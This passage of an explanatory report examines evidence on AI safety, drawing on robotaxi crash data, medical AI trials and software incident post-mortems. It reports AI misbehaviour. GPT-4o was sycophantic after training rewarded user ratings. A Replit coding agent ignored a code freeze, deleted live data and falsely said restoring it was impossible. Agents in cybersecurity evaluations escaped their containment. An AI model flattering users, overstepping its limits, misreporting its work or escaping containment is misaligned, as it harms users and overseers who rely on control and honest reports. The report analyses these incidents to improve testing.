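One objection, which Quartz reported in July 2026, is that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Both analyses partly address this by excluding freeways from the human data. They can't adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage broken down that way, and neither shows how the cars perform in snow, which the cities in the study rarely get. Differences in speed limits may also affect the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

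Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, so fewer people are there to get hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured the effect for driverless cars from several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of their more serious crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. Counting only cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty seats explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes. Empty cars may exaggerate the benefit, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

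Critics can also object to the comparison with average drivers, who include drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average doesn't make a self-driving car "safe", but it does show what happens when these cars replace typical driving. In a harder test against newer human-driven cars with better safety features, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles.

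Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crash involvements. Waymo could show a statistically significant reduction only if its cars had been in at most one. It doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and says it hasn't driven enough miles to do so.

Waymo's cars also used many versions of the software over these miles. The company's total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so its cars drove more than a third of these miles in the first half of 2026. Waymo defends pooling the versions as normal practice in road-safety research. Pooling is reasonable for judging the company's record, but it doesn't show how safe the latest version is.

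Other companies don't publish enough mileage to compare crash rates, so Jang's study compares the mix of crash types instead. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In rear-end crashes, the driverless car was far more often the one in front. This method can't show who crashes more, because a crash type's share can also fall when other types become more common.

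Even the mix of crashes is hard to measure, because companies tow robotaxis that can't resume driving themselves, however light the damage. If any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, minor bumps while reversing look about ten times as common among robotaxis as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

### Recalls and failed repairs

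Waymo has had a series of recalls despite its low crash rate. One concerned robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo said it finished installing corrective software on November 17, 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating on November 6, 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the November 2025 completion date.

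This proves that the repair was incomplete, but it may still have helped. Waymo's mileage was growing quickly, so the number of incidents could rise while the rate fell. Publicity may also have led more people to report incidents. The best measure of exposure would be the number of stopped school buses that the cars met before and after the repair.

Keeping cars out of closed freeway lanes has been harder. Dent (2026), in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, reported a June recall of cars that could enter construction zones at speed. Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes two of the incidents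 behind the decision: three cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the ban was Waymo's second halt in California that year.

At the end of November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a fuller solution. The other concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected with new software.

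None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have affected the crash comparison even if it had included freeways. Crash records can miss dangerous driving behavior that has not yet hurt anyone. Records of traffic violations can reveal it earlier, but they don't show how many injuries it would cause.

### The Epic sepsis model at another hospital

In medicine, researchers often begin with external validation, which tests whether a model works on patients from a hospital not involved in its development. The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, but there was little independent evidence about it.

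*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the alert threshold examined in the study, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

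Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A later Michigan study of the original model, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), suggested why it had performed well elsewhere. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently been picking up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, which raises its measured accuracy but does not make it useful as a warning.

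External validation can reveal that a model performs poorly, but a good result doesn't show that patients benefit, because staff may ignore the model's alerts or already know about the problems they flag.

### The MASAI trial

A randomized trial can test the benefit directly. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read it, or two if its score was among the highest.

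The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
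| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. Lund University, which ran the trial, headlined its announcement *AI support in breast cancer screening: "Fewer missed cancer cases"*. That is true of the women in the trial, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

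The evidence on detection is stronger. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, as *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* recounts. These extra cancers also explain most of the gain in sensitivity. If the interval-cancer rate had been 1.76 in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been

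6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) ≈ 78%

Finding more cancers helps patients only if some of those cancers would otherwise have harmed them. An expert panel considers this likely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*). The trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

Its results are also specific to one way of using AI. In another Swedish study, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and in a Korean study, it supported a single radiologist. The review advises against combining the three results because the studies addressed different questions.

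A large German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, also found more cancers with AI. Its radiologists chose when to use AI, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups. In MASAI, random assignment made the groups similar from the start.

### Recalls of medical devices

Most AI medical devices reach the US market without a trial like MASAI. A manufacturer can often get clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, examined recalls of AI medical devices that the US regulator had authorized by November 2024. Of the 950 devices, 60 accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of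 the recalls came within a year of authorization.

Recalls were more common among devices whose manufacturers had reported no clinical validation. Testing on patients would plausibly have caught some of the faults, but this comparison can't prove it. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault, or they may skimp on validation. A recall requires somebody to find a fault and act on it, so a device with no recalls may be sound or may have few users.

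### Catching a decline after release

Even a well-validated model can get worse as its patients change. Davis and colleagues (2017) followed models over nine years as they predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk, which a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed.

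The Epic sepsis model provides an example of a sudden change. In a 2021 study of 24 US hospitals, its daily alerts rose by 43% when COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Alerts per patient had therefore more than doubled:

1.43 / 0.65 = 2.2

The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 after staff noticed the extra alerts, so in that sense monitoring worked. But the number of alerts alone can't show whether a model has got worse, since many of the new patients really were very ill.

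To find out, a hospital needs to know which patients had the disease, which can take a long time to learn. Suppose a screening programme's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. Detecting that drop with 80% probability takes about 140 cancers, which means screening roughly 17,000 women at MASAI's cancer rates. The programme must also wait up to two years for the interval cancers to appear.

Changes in a system's inputs show up sooner than changes in its results, but they are a poor substitute for measuring the results. Kore and colleagues (2024) found that chest X-rays changed detectably at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, while their model's accuracy hardly changed. An alarm based on the inputs would have correctly detected the shift but wrongly suggested that the model was performing worse.

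An update can also suddenly change a model's performance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the system used in the MASAI trial. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update seems harmless or beneficial, but the trial tested only the older version.

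These studies are good evidence that performance changes after release and that records can reveal the change. But they used old data, so they don't show how often routine monitoring catches a decline before it harms patients.

### Why the records rarely show which measure worked

Waymo's crash record reflects the combined effect of its software, its sensors, its choice of streets, the remote staff who advise the cars and the tests each new version must pass. The record is strong evidence that together these lead to fewer injury crashes than human driving on similar roads. It can't show how much simulation or a backup sensor contributed, because the company uses all these measures at once.

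The freeway ban should now reduce closed-lane incidents on freeways to zero. The drop would not be evidence that Waymo's new software works, since the cars aren't driving there, but someone could easily credit the software because Waymo will probably improve it in the meantime.

MASAI comes closer to isolating a cause because it assigned women to AI-supported reading at random. But the AI support included both marks on the images and risk scores that showed radiologists where to concentrate, and either or both may explain the additional cancers detected. Separating their effects would take a trial with more groups.

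A robotaxi company could run a similar experiment by installing a new safety measure in a random half of its cars. Because crashes are so rare, the result would take a long time. If the measure cut injury crashes by a quarter, from 0.67 to 0.50 per million miles, each half of the fleet would need to drive more than 300 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. That is more than Waymo's cars had driven in total by June 2026. The company could get an answer sooner by counting more common events, such as hard braking, but it would then have to show that reducing these events also reduces injuries.

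## Incident reports: failures that passed the tests

A good incident report can show which safeguard failed, which crash and patient records rarely do. After a serious failure, software companies often publish a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and what they will change. The most useful ones also describe the tests that the faulty version had passed.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

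On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

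Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests, aimed mostly at malicious users. Experts tried the model by hand, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares two versions. The model generally did well on the questions, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch the model based on the users' response.

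The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's training had also used those ratings as a reward signal. A model that had learned to flatter people for ratings would therefore do well in the test.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday; the restoration took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let bad behaviour block a release even if the only evidence is testers' judgement.

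OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The New York Times, the team responsible for the model's tone had called it too sycophantic and warned against the release, and managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. If that is right, a sycophancy test would only have confirmed what staff had already reported, and the promise to let such warnings block a release matters more than the test.

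### Three serving defects at Anthropic, August 2025

In August 2025 a growing number of users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three defects in the systems that run the model:

- From August 5, some requests for Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, went to servers configured for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in how the servers shared the load sent more requests astray, and the figure reached 16% in the worst hour.
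- On August 25, a wrong setting began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might suddenly contain a Thai word.
- At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip.

The compiler problem started with a different bug, which Anthropic noticed in December 2024. Its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when the model should always choose it. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. In a simplified example, one step records the highest probability as 0.4010 while another rounds it to 0.4004, so a search for a token with a probability of at least 0.4010 finds nothing.

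Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. At certain batch sizes, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, even though the chips were working properly. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it, or on whether debugging tools were on.

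Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These checks didn't reveal the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The scores were also noisy, and Anthropic wasn't running its quality evaluations continuously on the production servers. Users noticed the problem, but their reports were confusing because each defect caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

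Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, reversed the other two changes between September 2 and 12, and replaced the shortcut with an exact method. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and promised to run evaluations continuously on production systems.

### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live data in an incident that did not involve an update. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran the destructive commands anyway, after some database queries came back empty.

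*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists this agent among those that seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in use, but does not describe the assessments. A test of programming skill would probably have missed the main weaknesses, which were that the agent's development work shared a database with the customer's live data and that nothing in the software enforced the freeze.

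The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. SaaStr attributes the false claim partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups.

NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a post-mortem. Within days Replit began separating development databases from live ones. It also improved the restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans.

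According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. But when a user publishes an app, any tables or columns the agent has deleted from the development database also disappear from the live one. A mistaken deletion could still destroy live data if the user publishes without noticing it.

Replit's changes also protect only its own customers. In April 2026, an agent deleted three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* (Baba Aissa, 2026). The founder blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed the founder. Agents have even caused incidents during testing. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations from 2026 in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

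### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) is a more recent post-mortem with a similar level of detail. It describes three changes that made the company's programming agent worse:

| Introduced | Change | What the tests showed | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Less reasoning by default, because long pauses made the program seem frozen | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | April 7 |
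| March 26 | Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | No fault | April 10 |
| April 16 | An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer | No fault in several weeks of testing | April 20 |

The tests did detect the downside of reducing the default reasoning, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The March 26 change was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made the software do so again at every later turn. The agent kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier decisions.

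This mistake got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and many staff were using a different version of the program from the public one. Even when engineers tested the public version, an unrelated display change hid the mistake in most sessions. It took them over a week to find the cause.

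Engineers found the effect of the word limits by removing lines from the agent's instructions and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With many evaluations, one could show a drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the drop appears in two models.

Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version, run broad evaluations for every change to the instructions, and release risky changes gradually. It also asked two models to review the faulty code from March. Opus 4.7 found the mistake when it was given enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is weak evidence that automated review will catch the next mistake, because the test covered one known bug and Anthropic did not report the number of false alarms.

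As in 2025, users noticed the problem before the evaluations detected it. This time, Anthropic could immediately rule out the servers, where the earlier defects had been. The new faults were in the software between the model and the user. The 2025 improvements may have worked where they applied, but they did not prevent a different kind of fault.

### How the faults got past the tests

Some of the tests did not measure the property that failed. OpenAI's question sets could not detect sycophancy, and a test of an agent's programming skill does not show whether it will obey a code freeze. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about such creatures, and the tendency had spread to answers without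 that personality. Reports from users and employees, rather than an evaluation, revealed the problem. By the time researchers found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it developed the same tendency.

An average can also hide a fault that affects a small share of the answers. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per answer were therefore

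(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as common with that personality as without it.

Anthropic's routing error shows how hard it can be to detect such a fault from an overall score. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally got 80% of test questions right, and every misrouted request got a wrong answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score would fall by

0.8% × 80% = 0.64 percentage points

Anthropic would have needed two separate samples of about 62,000 questions each to have an 80% chance of detecting this by comparing them. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, about 180 questions per sample would have been enough.

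But those questions would have had to reach the model the same way users' requests did. An evaluation that bypasses the faulty router can't detect the error, however many questions it contains. Similarly, staff who use a different version of Claude Code, or never leave a session idle, are testing a different system from the one customers use.

The small overall share also understates how many people were affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had this happen repeatedly, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

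Finally, some people gave warnings but had no power to enforce them. OpenAI's testers could express doubts about the release but not block it. Lemkin's eleven warnings were text that the agent could ignore, whereas a permission gate would have blocked the command.

However, if every warning could stop a release, some good releases would be delayed too. OpenAI had made five earlier major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, but it does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Without that record, nobody can tell how many good releases such a rule would delay.

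### What incident reports can't show

Incident reports usually don't include the totals needed to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million, but the company's longer account of the incident doesn't estimate what share of answers were sycophantic. Anthropic's figures for misrouted requests are unusually informative, though they don't show how many of the answers were worse.

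Collecting more reports does not solve this problem. Entry numbers in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, reach at least 1,697. That entry concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman, which is human misuse rather than a system fault. The total also depends on how many people use AI systems and report incidents.

The party at fault often writes the report and decides what to include. The Times's account of the GPT-4o release came from outside OpenAI, but most companies' internal decisions don't get that kind of scrutiny. Customers also have their own interests, as in the argument over PocketOS.

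Early reports can also be incomplete without any intention to mislead. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic blamed a single software rollout for 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1. The later post-mortem described two more defects, one of which had begun nearly three weeks before that rollout.

The public seldom hears about failures that testing prevents. If tests stopped 99 of every 100 faulty releases, outsiders would see only the one that got through, and a collection of such cases would make testing look useless. In a rare exception, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

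Pan and colleagues call for reporting standards that pair each incident with its exposure. To show how often testing prevents failures, companies would also have to publish how many releases they tested and how many they stopped.

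## What practitioners do and what standards require

Few companies publish post-mortems, so researchers who want to learn how the others check their AI systems have to ask the people who build them. Standards bodies and lawmakers have been setting out what those people should do, but hardly anyone has measured whether following a standard makes failures rarer.

### How developers check their agents

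Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in use or on trial. They also interviewed 20 development teams. Every survey question was optional, and only 31 people with such systems said how they evaluate them. They could choose more than one method. The intervals below are Wilson intervals calculated from the published shares:

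| Method | Share using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 74% | 57% to 86% |
| A language model as judge | 52% | 35% to 68% |
| Rule-based checks | 42% | 26% to 59% |

The intervals understate the true uncertainty because they assume a random sample, but the researchers recruited people through agent conferences, an online course and social media. Their main results include no figure for mathematical proof.

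Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system. The other five had built their own benchmarks. Building one can take months in regulated fields because there is no public data. Developers of coding agents can check the output by compiling the code and running its tests, but a team whose AI agent handles insurance may learn of a mistake only when somebody loses money or a patient's approval arrives late.

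All the interviewed teams that used a language model as judge also used human reviewers. On some teams, the judge rated its confidence in each answer, and experts checked the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. Teams also limited what their agents could do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and one interviewed team's agent could write bug reports but not change the live system.

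The data date from April to November 2025, so teams may give newer models more freedom. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates.

### Four ways of deciding to trust a system

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence in March and April 2026. They picked people for variety, so the study can't show how common any practice is. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently and does nothing else. They disagreed about how to establish this, and the researchers describe four approaches:

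- **Measuring outcomes:** A developer of airline crew-planning software judges it by its results. The airlines had long relied on optimization programs whose workings they couldn't see.
- **Engineering discipline:** A consultant on underwater vehicles divides a mission into about 250 parts and takes each one seriously.
- **Statistical acceptance:** A defence architect lets the wording of answers vary if the facts are right, and wants to monitor the system for gradual changes.
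- **Containment:** A government team never lets the language model see citizens' raw personal data.

The consultant also said that engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. It went off course after the third obstacle. The change had bypassed one safeguard, but the emergency shutdown still worked.

Several interviewees said the AI output they had to check was growing faster than people's capacity to check it. That is worrying if most teams depend on human review.

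Neither study can show how many errors these practices catch. "Human review" might mean an expert who checks every answer or a manager who glances at a few. People with successful systems may also be more willing to talk about them.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure they designed for outside assessors to review the evidence. They borrow a distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a company's records and assurance also examines how the company produced them. The assessor interviews people ranging from managers to those the system affects, scores the work against a list of good practices and recommends improvements.

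The researchers tried the procedure on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They report early evidence that the procedure is usable and finds problems specific to each system. But they applied it themselves and don't claim to have shown that a good development process causes good results.

### Functional safety and integrity levels

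In industries where equipment can injure people, engineers have long had to provide stronger evidence of safety when the danger is greater. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, engineers first list the hazards, then work out how reliable each protective function has to be.

Suppose somebody reaches into a running packing machine about once every five years, which would cause a serious injury if nothing stopped the machine. If the company will tolerate one such injury in 1,000 years, the protective stop can fail in at most

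5 / 1,000 = 1 in 200 cases

This puts it in the second of four safety integrity levels, which covers failure rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for functions that rarely have to act.

Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from records of how parts wear out. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard recommends development and testing methods, which become stricter at higher levels. The assessor must also be more independent at higher levels. Another person in the same company can do the assessment at the lowest level, while the highest requires a separate organization.

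Suppose the company replaces the machine's light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when a hand breaks one, with a camera and a neural network that recognizes hands. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test of that code, but no line of code implements "recognize a hand in a wet glove".

The failure rate is no easier to establish. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than 1 hand in 200 takes 600 trials without a miss under the factory's own conditions, and another 600 after each retraining.

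*Functional safety and AI systems*, a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report (TR 5469), sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class with existing safety standards. A small decision tree that a person can read might qualify. For the second, existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and methods that would give adequate evidence of them. For the third, nobody knows a sufficient set of properties and methods.

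The report also covers how directly the AI affects safety. The company could keep the light curtain and use the camera only to slow the machine when a worker approaches. If the camera can't interfere with the curtain, the network's mistakes don't weaken the protective stop. The Simplex design uses the same idea.

A technical report contains advice, so nobody can be certified against it. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to provide requirements, guidance and worked examples. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train it. Bosch and colleagues interviewed a designer of driver-assistance systems who helps develop ISO/PAS 8800. He said that the methods for assuring such systems are several steps behind the systems already on the road.

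### The safety case and its critics

That interviewee complained mainly that engineers can't yet write a convincing safety case for these systems. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. For the packing machine, the main claim might be that the machine won't seriously injure anyone more than once in 1,000 years. This would depend on narrower claims, for example that the light curtain detects hands and that the brake stops the blade in time. Each narrower claim needs test results or calculations, and the writers must list assumptions such as regular maintenance of the brake.

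Writing the argument down lets other people find its gaps. The argument can also use different kinds of evidence, which suits AI systems that can't meet a fixed list of required methods.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment on separately written programs with John Knight, has criticized safety cases because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A British inquiry found a similar problem after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers in the design. According to the inquiry's 2009 report, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

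The accident supports Leveson's advice to look for ways the system could be unsafe, preferably with people who didn't write the safety case, though one accident doesn't show how often safety cases fail.

Frequent updates are another difficulty, since a case for one version may not hold for the next. The driver-assistance architect plans to collect evidence over four or five future releases instead of verifying each one separately. This is realistic, but customers will be using the early releases before all the evidence has been collected.

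### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Many systems for screening job applicants count as high-risk. A high-risk system's instructions for use must state its level of accuracy and how the provider measured it.

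Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs become future training data. Developers must also protect systems against attacks such as tampering with training data or altering inputs to cause mistakes.

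The article sets no pass mark. A system that is right 96% of the time might be good enough for naming fruit but not for rejecting job applicants. European technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once the European Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows them will be presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to finish the most important standards by the end of 2026.

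Article 15 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to delay it, partly because the standards were late. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. There is therefore no record yet of how well the article works.

### The four stages of TEVV-Athlon

The United States has taken a more flexible approach. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, describes how an organization can design its own assessment. The assessment tests a system through Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, the draft's term for components linked to what the organization wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. The supermarket scale can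 illustrate them, with invented results:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The shop decides what it needs to know: whether the scale will reduce wrong prices without making customers wait longer.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses to measure wrong prices and waiting times. It plans one test with photographs and another with customers, and decides how staff will record the results.
3. **Apply and measure.** The scale gets 96% of 2,000 photographs right. Staff then recheck 1,000 purchases and find 14 errors among 700 with loose fruit and 60 among 300 with bagged fruit. The scale was right in 92.6% of purchases.
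4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** The shop asks what these results justify. The error rate was 2% for loose fruit and 20% for bags, so it could introduce the scale and ask customers to take fruit out of the bag. It also notes that the trial included no summer fruit.

A shop could follow all four stages and still not think to test bags. NIST took comments on the draft until October 6, 2026, and the framework is too new for anyone to know whether it leads to better decisions.

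### The AI institutes' guidance

In July 2026 government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU issued more specific advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. Like the American draft, it starts with the purpose of the evaluation. It then advises evaluators to repeat each question, report the uncertainty, keep full logs and compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. They should also check that the way the model is served hasn't degraded it, as happened with Claude in August 2025.

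The guidance warns against tuning prompts and settings on the questions used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test. This makes the test fairer but less precise. On a 500-question benchmark, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If only 125 questions are left for the final test, the margin is 7 points. Evaluators with small benchmarks should probably reserve a larger share for the final test.

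The institutes leave out agents, deliberate attacks, and the interpretation of results, which is the last stage of the American framework. The two documents work well together because one helps an organization decide what to find out and the other helps an evaluator measure part of it properly. Neither sets a standard for how good a result has to be.

### Does following a standard reduce failures?

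*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report that NIST published in January 2026, found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and almost none for emerging technologies such as AI. One reason is that people often treat publishing a standard as the goal.

Lane proposes asking what would have happened without the standard. Suppose that companies that adopt one cut their failures from 10 to 6 per 100,000 requests, while other companies go from 12 to 9. The adopters improved by 4, but the others improved by 3 without the standard. The estimated effect is

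(10 − 6) − (12 − 9) = 1 failure per 100,000 requests

This calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount. That may not be true, because adoption is usually voluntary and careful companies may be more likely to adopt. A company may also follow several standards, making it hard to tell which one helped. Lane's approach is well established in fields such as development economics, but nobody has yet applied it to an AI standard.

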